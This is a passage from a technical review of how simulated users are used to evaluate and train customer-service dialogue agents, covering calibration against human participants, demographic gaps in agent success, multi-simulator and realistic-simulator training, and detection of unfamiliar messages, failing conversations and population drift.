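Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. To look for such errors, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and counting the successes. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each did four of the tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

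American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, not far below the 50.0% for simulated customers. At individual levels the differences were much bigger. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated customers had failed in all five runs, Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where simulated customers had succeeded in three runs out of five, Americans managed 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues summarise such differences in a calibration error:

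$$\sum_{b} w_b\,\bigl|s_b^{\text{people}}-s_b^{\text{simulated}}\bigr|$$

Here $s_b$ is the success rate at difficulty level *b*, and $w_b$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For Americans, the error was 15.1 points.

Some of this pattern is probably regression to the mean. If the agent completes a task 30% of the time, it has a 17% chance of failing that task five times in a row. The task then joins the hardest group, and people will appear to do surprisingly well on it. Likewise, tasks on which, by luck, the agent does unusually well will look easier than they are. The levels were unstable. When the researchers told the simulated customers to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. They take this as evidence of how sensitive the simulators are to prompts, but repeating the runs with the original prompt might have moved many of the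 tasks too.

Everyone drew from the same tasks, so the comparison between groups of speakers doesn't depend on these levels in the same way. White Americans who described their everyday speech as Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 39.4% for Black Americans who mostly used African American Vernacular English. The gap is statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second rate comes from only 22 people.

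The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The simulated customers' average success rate of 50.0% almost exactly matches one group's rate and overstates the other's by about 11 points. A company that relied on simulation would not learn that its agent served some customers worse. The study doesn't establish why the agent did worse with them. The two groups' messages were about equally long and polite, but the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks with the second group, compared with 25.2% with the first. Dialect and race also coincide in this sample, so the study can't separate their effects.

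Participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria succeeded between 43.5% and 46.2% of the time, with no significant differences between countries. The simulated customers matched Indians less closely than young speakers of Standard American English, with errors of 18.9 and 13.0 points respectively. Prompt changes again had mixed results. Prompting for less politeness improved the match for Indians and Kenyans but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city improved the match with Indians by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and city worsened the match with Kenyans by 8.6 points.

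### How the two studies with people fit together

Both studies found that people are less polite than simulated customers and, on average, less successful. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues found them too hard on the most difficult tasks. Both can be true, since people may do worse on average over 165 tasks but better on a minority of them.

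Zhou and colleagues also calculated a calibration error, using more reliable difficulty levels averaged over all their simulators. With GPT-4o as the customer, the error was 9.6 points, compared with 15.1 in the smaller study. The agents and tasks differ, but we would expect a smaller error if chance had inflated the earlier one. Two groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points on this measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from people by the same amount, although it ranked near the bottom for human-like behaviour. A simulator can evidently predict how often an agent succeeds without behaving much like a person.

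This makes it harder to say why agents do worse with people. Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated customers remove the difficulty by volunteering information, tolerating errors and never getting angry, but none of their experiments varies these habits separately. Jain and Sandhu's results are evidence against volunteered information as a cause, since early disclosure barely changed how often GPT-5.5 succeeded.

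Seshadri and colleagues offer another explanation. They read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and the customer for 40.0%. With people, they blamed the agent for 24.5% and the customer for 62.2%. Much of the lower success with people may therefore come from participants who misread or only partly followed their instructions. A good agent could catch some of these slips by asking, but it can't know about details in the script that the participant never mentions, such as a garden hose.

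### Paid participants and real customers

That problem would be rarer in real use, where customers may be vague or change their minds but don't have to remember somebody else's wishes. Studies with role-playing participants could therefore make agents look worse than they are. However, screening the conversations could make agents look better, because it may remove careless or half-attentive participants, and such people also contact customer service. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to keep only the conversations where the participant had played the part well and answered the survey responsibly. In a trial on 51 conversations, the screening rejected 15, including 6 that a researcher considered acceptable.

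Being paid and having to pretend also change how participants behave. A participant with no money at stake might accept a wrong refund that a real customer would dispute, or might persist through a tedious exchange because the fee depends on finishing. Both studies also took all their goals from τ-bench, so the researchers replaced the simulated *U* with a human one but kept the benchmark's *P(g)*, the distribution of what customers want. Kim and colleagues did change the goals and got far worse results, but they tested a much older system with requests it couldn't fulfil.

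Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for a broad comparison of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. This would catch a simulator that favours the wrong agent, but it still relies on recruits rather than genuine users. Ai, Raux and colleagues had already compared the two groups for spoken dialogue systems in 2007, but none of the studies of language-model agents described here includes a customer with a problem of their own. A company could make this comparison by giving recruits goals taken from its real conversations, having them use the same agent, and checking the outcomes for both recruits and customers against its records.

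## Does training with more varied or more realistic simulated users prevent the failure?

Training an agent with several kinds of simulated user, or with one that behaves more like a person, improves its results with unfamiliar users but does not eliminate failures. In one study, a restaurant system trained with four simulated users succeeded in 92% of its conversations with people, compared with 84% for the best system trained with only one. In another, people preferred a chat assistant trained with a realistic simulated user to the original assistant 58% of the time, while training with an ordinary role-played user made no measurable difference.

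### Several simulated users at once

Liu, Jiang and colleagues introduced MUST, a framework for training one policy with several simulators, in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (2023). They added a simulator based on GPT, an early language model, to the six restaurant simulators built by Shi and colleagues. They used four of the seven for training: an agenda-based simulator with template sentences, an agenda-based simulator with retrieved sentences, a learned model with templates, and the GPT simulator. They kept the other three for testing.

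Developers can combine simulators in several ways. If the system trains with one after another, it may forget how to handle the earlier ones. A developer can instead pool the simulators' conversations and train a single merged simulator on them, but this fixes each simulator's share of the data in advance. Choosing a simulator at random for each conversation avoids both problems, but wastes training time on users that the system already handles well.

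Liu and colleagues' preferred version therefore adjusts the choice as training goes on. They treat it as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between the best machine so far and the less familiar ones. The procedure is:

1. For the first 40,000 of 100,000 training steps, choose among the simulators with equal probability.
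2. After that, pause at regular intervals and measure the system's success rate $\bar x_j$ with each simulator *j*.
3. Add a bonus that depends on how often the system has practised with that simulator.
4. Turn the results into probabilities, with higher ones for simulators that the system handles badly.
5. Draw simulators with these probabilities until the next pause, updating the policy after each conversation.

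With *t* as the number of steps in this phase, $T_j$ as the number of times simulator *j* has come up, and *c* as a constant, the rule is

$$\hat x_j=\bar x_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}},\qquad p_j\propto\frac{1}{\hat x_j-c\,\min_i\bar x_i}.$$

Suppose the system succeeds 90% of the time with one simulator and 60% with another. With *c* at 0.5 and no bonuses, the two fractions are 1/0.6 and 1/0.3, so the harder simulator gets two thirds of the training conversations. In the actual training run, the system took longest to learn with the agenda-based simulator that used retrieved sentences, which got 45.1% of the conversations.

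In the standard bandit rule, the bonus favours options that have had few tries. In the published formula, a larger score lowers the probability of selection, so the bonus makes rarely used simulators less likely to be chosen. This probably matters little, because a simulator's bonus is below five percentage points once it has had 10,000 conversations, and the random draw still gives every simulator a chance.

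These are the success rates in percent. Each simulator score comes from 200 conversations, and each human score from 50, with five people holding ten conversations each:

| System trained with | Three unseen simulators | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 80.7 | 76 |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 92.3 | 84 |
| Learned, templates | 72.3 | 34 |
| GPT | 81.8 | 58 |
| One merged simulator | 91.3 | 90 |
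| Four simulators, equal chances | 93.4 | 92 |
| Four simulators, adjusted chances | 94.7 | 92 |

Training with all four simulators clearly beats training with a badly chosen one, but its advantage over training with the best single simulator is much less certain. The 2.4-point gain with unseen simulators comes entirely from one of the three, where success rose from 82% to 90%. With people, the difference is 46 successes against 42, which could easily be chance. The version that adjusted each simulator's chance of being used learned faster than the version with equal chances, but people did equally well with both.

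The unseen simulators also closely resembled the ones used in training. One followed the same agenda with generated sentences, and the other two used the same kind of learned model as one of the training simulators. The results are therefore stronger evidence about new combinations of familiar behaviours than about new behaviours.

The scores from human testers may also be unreliable. The system trained with the learned simulator and templates succeeded in 34% of conversations with this study's five testers, but a system of the same design scored 78% with the 100 people in Shi and colleagues' trial. That trial gave half credit for partly solved problems, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. With only five testers, a few people's habits can change the result a lot.

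Training with more simulators can also expose a system to more simulator errors. *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Tang, Kulkarni and Yang, 2021) introduces I-SEE, which trains the system with a varied set of learned user models, but only in short, occasional stretches, so that errors in the generated conversations have less influence on the policy. I-SEE improved several systems on the MultiWOZ tasks.

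### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of simulated users' realism by training all their assistants from the same three-billion-parameter language model with the same reinforcement learning method. The same two language models score each conversation for helpfulness, and these scores provide the reward. A training run uses about 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five turns.

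The simulators all use the same 14-billion-parameter model, and each receives a short summary of what a real user wanted. There are four versions:

- A basic role-played user writes the whole user side of the conversation.
- A second role-played user starts with a real person's opening message and writes the rest.
- A third also starts with a real message, but has a persona chosen at random for each conversation. It may be impatient, type carelessly or ask side questions that the assistant can't answer. The personas are based on the uncooperative behaviours that Shim and colleagues used to test agents.
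- A trained simulator starts with a real message and continues as a real user might, after additional training on about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and chatbots.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. It received each real conversation up to a certain point, wrote the next reply, and was rewarded for that reply alone.

The first results column below comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held back from WildChat. The assistant writes the last reply, and three language models not used in training check it against about 11 requirements. The other two columns are helpfulness scores out of 100 in simulated conversations. The unseen trained user in the last column was trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer models.

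| Assistant trained with | Requirements met (%) | Score with basic role-played user | Score with unseen trained user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-played user | 53.6 | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-played, real opening | 56.6 | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-played, real opening and personas | 57.7 | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Trained simulator | 61.5 | 88.7 | 82.8 |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0 | 87.8 | 80.9 |

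These assistants all look equally good when tested only with the basic role-played user. Differences appear with the unseen trained user and in the real conversations. The assistant trained with the trained simulator does at least as well as the others in every column, even with the role-played user, which was not used in its training. The last column may favour it slightly, because the same method produced both trained simulators. WildBench has no simulated user, so that advantage doesn't apply there.

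Personas are an easy way to add variety because they only require different instructions. Training with personas raised the assistant's score with the unseen trained user by about two points. But in a direct comparison on WildBench, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them only 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Telling a role-played user to be difficult seems to help a little, but much less than training the simulator on what people wrote.

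Using a larger model for the persona version doesn't close the gap either. Suh and colleagues replaced the original model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, not significantly different from the original 57.7%. Assistants trained with the trained simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%, and the improvement from the largest was significant. They suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without writing more like a user, while a larger trained simulator learns people's habits more accurately.

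The last row of the table is the least favourable result for simulation. An assistant that never practised with a simulated user did better on WildBench than all three trained with role-played users, and about as well as the one trained with the trained simulator. WildBench suits this assistant unusually well because it tests what the assistant practised, writing one reply to a real conversation. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the trained simulator scored between one and two points higher than this one. Still, a company that has enough real conversations to build a trained simulator could first try training its assistant on them directly.

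### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each participant chose a topic and talked to two unnamed assistants for at least five turns. Both replies appeared side by side, the participant picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. With ties counting as half a win, the results were:

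| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-played user vs original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained simulator vs original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained simulator vs basic role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people noticed no overall improvement. This is strong evidence that a large gain in simulation can bring users no benefit. Training with the trained simulator helped, although people still preferred the original assistant about 40% of the time.

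The human trial doesn't show which part of the realism mattered. The trained simulator started from real opening messages, while the basic role-played user made up its own, so the two differed in more than their follow-ups. The trial also left out the assistants trained with role-played users that had real openings or personas, so it can't show whether personas would have been enough. On WildBench, the trained simulator's assistant beat the one trained with a role-played user and real openings 60.0% of the time, which suggests that realistic follow-ups matter.

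These were also open-ended writing tasks, and the benefit may be smaller for bookings. On WildBench, the trained simulator's advantage over the basic role-played user was 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but there was no significant difference in maths or coding, where answers are usually right or wrong. Suh and colleagues conclude that the training improved how the assistant engages with users but barely affected its ability to solve problems, and a booking requires both. Participants also sometimes disliked this assistant when they wanted a short reply or a strict format, as customers of a booking system often do.

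A developer also couldn't simply use this simulator for customer service. Suh and colleagues point out that it learned from general chat and short summaries of a goal, while a τ-bench customer has to follow long, detailed instructions. Trained simulators had difficulty following such instructions in the study with 451 participants.

A trained simulator may also become less realistic as the assistant trains with it. It learned how people respond to the chatbots in its data, but the assistant's replies change during training and may lead to conversations unlike any in that data. The assistant could then benefit from unrealistic responses. One remedy is to start each practice conversation from the middle of a real one and simulate only the next few turns. This limits how far the simulator can drift from realistic behaviour, but the assistant may then fail to learn to ask questions that prevent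 problems later in the conversation. Another remedy is to collect new conversations between people and the changed assistant and retrain the simulator on them, although simulation was supposed to reduce the need to collect such data.

### Teaching a simulator to be difficult

*MIMESIS* combines the two strategies by teaching a trained simulator a range of difficult behaviours. The researchers took a nine-billion-parameter model and trained it to predict people's next messages, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections. They then trained it on 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. From these, the simulator learned to write a thought, hidden from the agent, before each message.

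A language model searched the same 2,155 conversations for difficult behaviour and grouped what it found into 13 patterns. Five concern what users want: judging answers by a standard they never stated, adding requirements late, ruling out the proposed solution with new restrictions, switching to another goal, and asking for too much at once. Four concern information: not answering a question, leaving something out and blaming the assistant, contradicting themselves, and relying on a false claim. The other four are persisting with an impossible request, complaining without explaining, giving up midway, and being rude. Unstated standards were the most common, at 41% of the cases.

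The simulator practised these patterns in customer-support conversations, through reinforcement learning. A language model scored each conversation for whether the behaviour appeared (*e*), whether it came at a sensible moment (*p*), how natural it was (*n*), and whether the user kept to the facts of the scenario (*c*). The reward was

$$r=\frac{2e+1.5p+n+0.5c}{5}.$$

The reward was halved if the simulated user announced the behaviour instead of showing it. This happened in 41% of the nine-billion-parameter model's practice conversations at first, but had largely stopped after 50 training steps. In a third of the scenarios, the user had no special behaviour to show, so that the simulator wouldn't learn to be difficult all the time.

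Keeping to the scenario counts for only a tenth of the reward, and the simulator can overdo a trait. One τ-bench customer is reluctant to share personal information. The human participant playing this customer asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then provided them. The simulated customer kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer, so an agent that follows its identity rules can't complete the order. Training with such a customer could teach the agent that a correct procedure doesn't work.

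### Nine unfamiliar simulated users

For the main test, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter agent, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with their own simulator. They trained it in five environments, including travel planning and customer service based on τ-bench, and kept three more for testing only. In the test, nine other models played the user, including five general-purpose models and four built to simulate people.

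They also tried adding coaching, in which another model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next messages after a practice conversation and writes notes on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent that can see these notes then estimates how likely each word of the original replies is. Training gives more weight to the words that the notes make more likely, and the finished agent works without notes.

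The first row below gives the published averages. The others are averages over the nine users, calculated from the published results for selected environments:

| Environment | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with *MIMESIS* | With coaching added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |
| FunctionGym | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| SearchGym (test only) | 46.2 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| TravelGym | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
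| TauGym (customer service) | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |

The gain over training with GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points across the nine users, and coaching increased it each time. The environments use different scoring scales, so these averages aren't success rates. The agents' rankings within each environment support the same conclusion.

In customer service, the more realistic simulated user helped much less, adding only 1.4 points. Practice with either simulated user still helped a great deal, since the agent scored 2.4 in TauGym before this training. The more realistic one improved the score with five of the nine users, left it unchanged with two and lowered it with two. With Osim-8B, which came closest to people on τ-bench in the researchers' own comparison, the agent scored 10.3 whichever simulator had trained it, and 6.7 with coaching. An agent this weak may fail mainly because it uses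 the tools badly, and a more realistic customer can't help much with that.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of variety and realism. Training on the 13 behaviours made the simulator more like people on τ-bench, raising its similarity score from 73.9 to 80.2 out of 100, but this compares two simulators, not agents trained with them. GPT-5.5 and the new simulator differ in much more than these behaviours, so any of the differences could explain the agent's improvement.

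### A success rate that may belong to another agent

*MIMESIS* also compares how often an agent succeeds on τ-bench with simulated customers and with people. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeds 63.6% of the time with people, and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when three leading general-purpose models play the customer. With simulators built to play customers, the success rate is within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

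However, Zhou and colleagues also measured a 63.6% success rate with people, and their agent was GPT-5.2. The human reference scores in the two papers match too, so the figure probably comes from Zhou and colleagues' conversations. If the simulated customers then talked to GPT-5.5, the gap of about 20 points reflects both easier customers and a newer agent. When Zhou and colleagues kept the agent the same, the highest success rate with a simulated customer was 77.8%.

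This also affects how accurate the simulator appears. Its calibration error was 6.9 points, the lowest of any simulator tested. But if GPT-5.5 would do better with people than GPT-5.2 did, simulated customers who keep it at GPT-5.2's rate are harder to serve than real ones. Judging realism from these figures would require running the same agent with both people and simulated customers.

### Success with new simulators and success with people

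A system that succeeds with unfamiliar simulators may still fail with people, because the simulators may share a weakness or rank systems in the wrong order, as they did with the GenTUS policies. Liu and colleagues provide evidence from people that variety helps, though with only 50 conversations per system. Suh and colleagues provide stronger evidence from people for realism, but in writing tasks and in comparison with the simplest role-played user. For bookings, the human evidence for realism comes from older systems trained with learned simulators, which had a clear advantage in Lin and colleagues' study and a small one in Kreyssig and colleagues' study. The agents in *MIMESIS* interacted only with simulated users.

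To test this directly for customer service, researchers could train three versions of the same tool-using agent, one with a role-played user, one with a mixture of users and one with a trained simulator, then have people attempt the same tasks with each version. The trained simulator would need customer-service conversations to learn from. Zhou and colleagues kept their conversations for testing, because a simulator trained on them would have an unfair advantage when compared with the same people. They recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluating it with different people and tasks.

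## How can a system tell that a user, or its users as a whole, have changed?

No simulator covers everything customers will do, so a company also needs to notice unfamiliar behaviour after launch. It can check during a conversation whether the latest message is unfamiliar or the task is going wrong, and it can compare thousands of conversations to see whether customers as a whole have changed. Checks on single conversations are still unreliable and raise many false alarms. Changes across many customers are easier to detect, but they don't necessarily mean the system is doing worse.

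### Three ways to score a message

Most detectors give each message a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The easiest score to compute is the model's own confidence. A classifier that sorts messages by intent (what the customer wants, such as a bank balance) gives each intent a probability, and if even the highest probability is low, that suggests none of the intents fits. But the probabilities add up to one across the intents the classifier knows, so it can give one of them a high probability even when the message belongs to none of them.

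A second score is a new message's distance from the training examples. A model turns each message into a list of numbers, giving similar messages similar lists, and the detector measures how far the new list is from those of the training messages. A third score is the disagreement among several separately trained models, or among several attempts by one model, since they tend to agree more on familiar messages than on others. This takes several times as much computation, and models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

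### Requests that the system doesn't support

Researchers have mostly tested these scores on out-of-scope requests, which are easier to label than unfamiliar but valid behaviour. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used test set, now called CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Labelling still took care, because when crowd workers received prompts designed to produce out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the results were out of scope.

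BERT identified the intent of about 96% of supported requests and, with a confidence threshold, recognised 52.3% of out-of-scope ones. Adding "out of scope" as a 151st intent raised the latter figure to 59.2% with 250 training examples, but lowered it to 40.3% with 100. The best system recognised 66.0% of out-of-scope requests.

Larson and colleagues paid less attention to false alarms, because a fallback reply only asks the customer to try again or explains what the system can do. When a customer behaves in a valid way that the system hasn't seen before, however, a false alarm is itself the failure, because the customer has to rephrase a request the system could have fulfilled.

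False alarms were common in a more recent test on messages from a live system. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) combines a small classifier with a language model. When a message is far from the training examples, the language model chooses between the classifier's top three intents and "out of scope". The researchers had no out-of-scope examples for training, so they paired ordinary messages with three wrong intents and trained the language model to reject all three.

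The test used 6,492 real messages. When the language model checked every message, this training raised the share of out-of-scope requests it caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the messages it rejected were supported requests. Checking only the most distant messages gave about the same overall score at a lower cost. The distance score also picked out supported requests that the classifier had misread.

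Other recent work uses a language model without a separate detector. The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) list the possible intents, define an out-of-scope label and include the preceding messages. The CLINC150 dataset, still used in work such as *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026), contains only single-message requests, so it can't test whether a detector flags an ordinary sentence at an unusual point in a conversation.

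### Familiar words at an unfamiliar moment

In the modified-bAbI bookings, the second refusal is new to the system but uses the same few sentences as the first. A score based only on the latest message can't distinguish the two refusals, so the detector has to take the conversation history into account.

*Improving Robustness of Neural Dialog Systems in a Data-Efficient Way* (Shalyminov and Lee, 2018) introduced turn dropout, a training method that replaces some of the user's messages with random words and teaches the system to answer them with a fallback reply. The rest of the conversation is left unchanged. The system learns to reject strange messages without any real examples of them.

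They trained three versions of a dialogue model on real restaurant conversations, then inserted two kinds of message into the test. The first were requests from other domains, such as weather and bus times, which call for the fallback reply. The second were valid restaurant requests with an apology in front ("So sorry man I want a moderately priced restaurant..."), which the system should handle as usual. The table gives the percentage of correct replies without and with turn dropout:

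| How the model reads a message | Requests from other domains | Valid requests with an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the words | 0 → 75.4 | 45.5 → 25.7 |
| Reads the words in order | 0 → 27.4 | 42.4 → 43.5 |
| Reads in order, with random variation in its summary | 0 → 53.0 | 41.3 → 40.7 |

The model that became best at rejecting foreign requests also lost 20 points on valid ones. That could be a bad trade-off for a company worried about unseen but valid behaviour. The loss isn't inevitable, since the third model learned to reject about half of the foreign requests while losing almost nothing on valid ones.

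Turn dropout teaches the model to judge a message in context, but the practice messages are nonsense, so it may not help with a second refusal in ordinary words. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) reports that a method that places counterfeit messages in a dialogue's context beat the best earlier dialogue models that had a detector. The average gain was more than 17 points in Precision@K, a measure of how often the top-ranked choices are right. Those tests also used out-of-domain requests.

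### Unfamiliar messages and failing conversations

Novel requests are not always a problem. "French, six of us, nothing fancy, Paris" may be far from every training example, yet a modern agent will probably book the table. A conversation can also need attention when nothing in its wording looks wrong, as when GALAXY confidently told a participant that a restaurant accepted pets, with no information to support it. Researchers working on agents therefore now often try to predict failure directly.

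The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failed conversation as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested confidence, self-assessment and disagreement with five language models on τ²-Bench and BFCL, another benchmark for tool use. Confidence was calculated from the probabilities that the agent gave to the words of its own messages and tool calls. How well it predicted success depended heavily on how the scores from different turns were combined. For one agent on telephone support, averaging one such score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23, meaning that greater confidence went with failure. Of 240 combinations of agent, task set and scoring rule, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, which is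 worse than chance. Averaging over turns, the approach in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), did roughly no better than chance on the airline tasks with any of the five agents.

For self-assessment, the agent read the transcript and judged whether it had succeeded. One version had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 on BFCL, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. For disagreement, the researchers ran each task three more times and compared the results. Comparing the agent's actions gave an average AUROC of 0.71, against 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.63 for confidence. For these averages, the researchers chose the best version of each method for each agent and task set after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose in advance would do worse.

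Disagreement between runs also fails as a signal when an agent makes the same mistake every time. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telephone-support tasks, and a score based on whether its runs reached the same outcome had an AUROC of 0.34. A company also can't ask a live customer to repeat the conversation three more times. A more practical version keeps the conversation so far and resamples only the agent's next action. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with one agent on 50 airline tasks, and the best AUROC was 0.59.

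Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, instead look for signs of trouble at each step. Their risk score for step *t* is

$$r_t=\max\left(U_t,\ \alpha D_{\text{repeat}},\ \beta D_{\text{tool}},\ \gamma D_{\text{user}}\right).$$

$U_t$ measures how improbable the content words were under the model, and $D_{\text{repeat}}$ measures how closely the agent is repeating itself. The other two terms measure the difference in meaning between a tool call and its result, and between the agent's message and the customer's reply. The weights α, β and γ put the terms on a comparable scale. The method takes the maximum because one bad step can ruin a conversation, then combines the average of the riskiest steps with the worst one. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across three agents and three τ²-Bench domains, and was higher than that of four other scores in every case.

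TRACER also seems to give early warnings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the retail tasks, it flagged 97.3% of failed conversations within the first fifth of their length. But this figure covers only failures, and a detector that flagged every conversation would score 100%. The reported AUROC of 0.673 for this agent and domain lets us estimate a minimum false alarm rate. If a share *f* of successful conversations also crosses the threshold, AUROC must be at least (1 − *f*) × 0.973, so *f* is at least 31% if the same score and threshold produced both figures.

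### How false alarms add up

A detector that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary messages may sound accurate. But a restaurant booking has about 17 turns, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{17}\approx 0.58.$$

If every alarm passed the conversation to staff, they would receive 58% of ordinary bookings. To keep this to 5%, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of messages.

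Real problems are also rare. Suppose the system can't handle 200 of 10,000 messages, and the detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It finds 160 real problems and raises 490 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its alarms are correct.

In practice, false alarms won't be independent, because a customer with an unusual style may trigger the detector repeatedly. Fewer conversations then contain a false alarm, but the same customers keep having to rephrase or wait for a person. A company should measure false alarms per conversation and compare them between groups of customers.

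*Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) measures how well detectors handle a related problem, finding the point where a conversation changes course. The best detector flagged 93% of the 316 conversations with a change, but also 35% of the 84 without one. A detector that compared recent messages with earlier ones in the same conversation raised a false alarm in 99% of those without a change, and overall did no better than a rule that always declares a change at the fourth message.

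### Have customers as a whole changed?

With many conversations, a company can ignore the oddities of any one customer and test whether a behaviour has become more common. Suppose 4% of conversations used to include a customer correcting the system, and this week 6% do. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the two shares, $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the numbers of conversations, and $\bar p$ as the share in both periods combined, the test statistic is

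$$z=\frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}.$$

If nothing has changed, *z* falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. With 1,000 conversations in each week, an observed increase from 4% to 6% gives a *z* of about 2.05, just outside that range. With 5,000, *z* is about 4.6, which would almost never happen by chance. With only 1,000 conversations a week, the test would detect a real increase of this size only a little more than half the time, so a small company may need to compare months instead of weeks. The test also assumes that conversations are independent, so if some customers call repeatedly, it is safer to count each customer once.

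A very large company may instead detect changes too small to matter. With 100,000 conversations a week, a rise from 4.0% to 4.2% gives a *z* of about 2.3. A company that tests 20 stable signals every week at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm a week.

For a behaviour with several categories, such as the mix of intents, many companies use the Population Stability Index:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_j(p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

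Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are category *j*'s shares in the two periods. PSI is the sum of the two measures that Mehri and colleagues use to compare real and simulated users. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one of 0.25 or more requires action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these thresholds have no statistical basis, because the PSI expected by chance depends on the sample sizes and the number of categories.

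The rise in corrections from 4% to 6% has a PSI of only 0.0085, so it would count as negligible under the usual rule, whatever the sample size. Multiplying PSI by $n_1n_2/(n_1+n_2)$ gives a figure that can be compared with a standard chi-squared distribution. For 5,000 conversations a week, the result is 21, far above the threshold of 3.84. The usual rule can also indicate a change when there is none. With 42 intents and 500 conversations in each period, the average PSI would be about 0.16 if nothing had changed, which counts as a moderate change by convention.

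PSI also becomes infinite for a behaviour that never occurred before, because its earlier share is zero. For such cases, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each period with the average of the two. When testing many signals, Ba uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

A classifier can sort free text into categories. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting a change in a model's inputs. The best was to run old and new inputs through an existing classifier and test whether its outputs had changed.

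### What a company can log without labels

Whether each reply was correct usually requires a person to check. Several other signals are available automatically, but each leaves something out:

| Signal | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Customers correcting or repeating themselves | Mistakes that customers don't notice, and corrections without words such as "sorry" or "no" |
| The model's average confidence | Confident mistakes |
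| Distance from training messages | Familiar sentences in an unfamiliar order |
| Mix of intents | New ways of pursuing the same goals, and requests assigned to the wrong intent |
| Fallback replies and transfers to staff | Unsupported requests that the system answers anyway |
| Tool errors and repeated calls | Valid calls with the wrong details |
| Conversation length and early exits | Whether a customer who left had given up or had what they needed |

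Even a real change in these signals may be harmless. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) gives the example of a web shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. The model still works after the shop's own advertising brings in more young people, but its predictions become wrong when a competitor's campaign later draws young customers away. Both events change the model's inputs, and a monitor can't identify the harmful change without data on which customers actually left.

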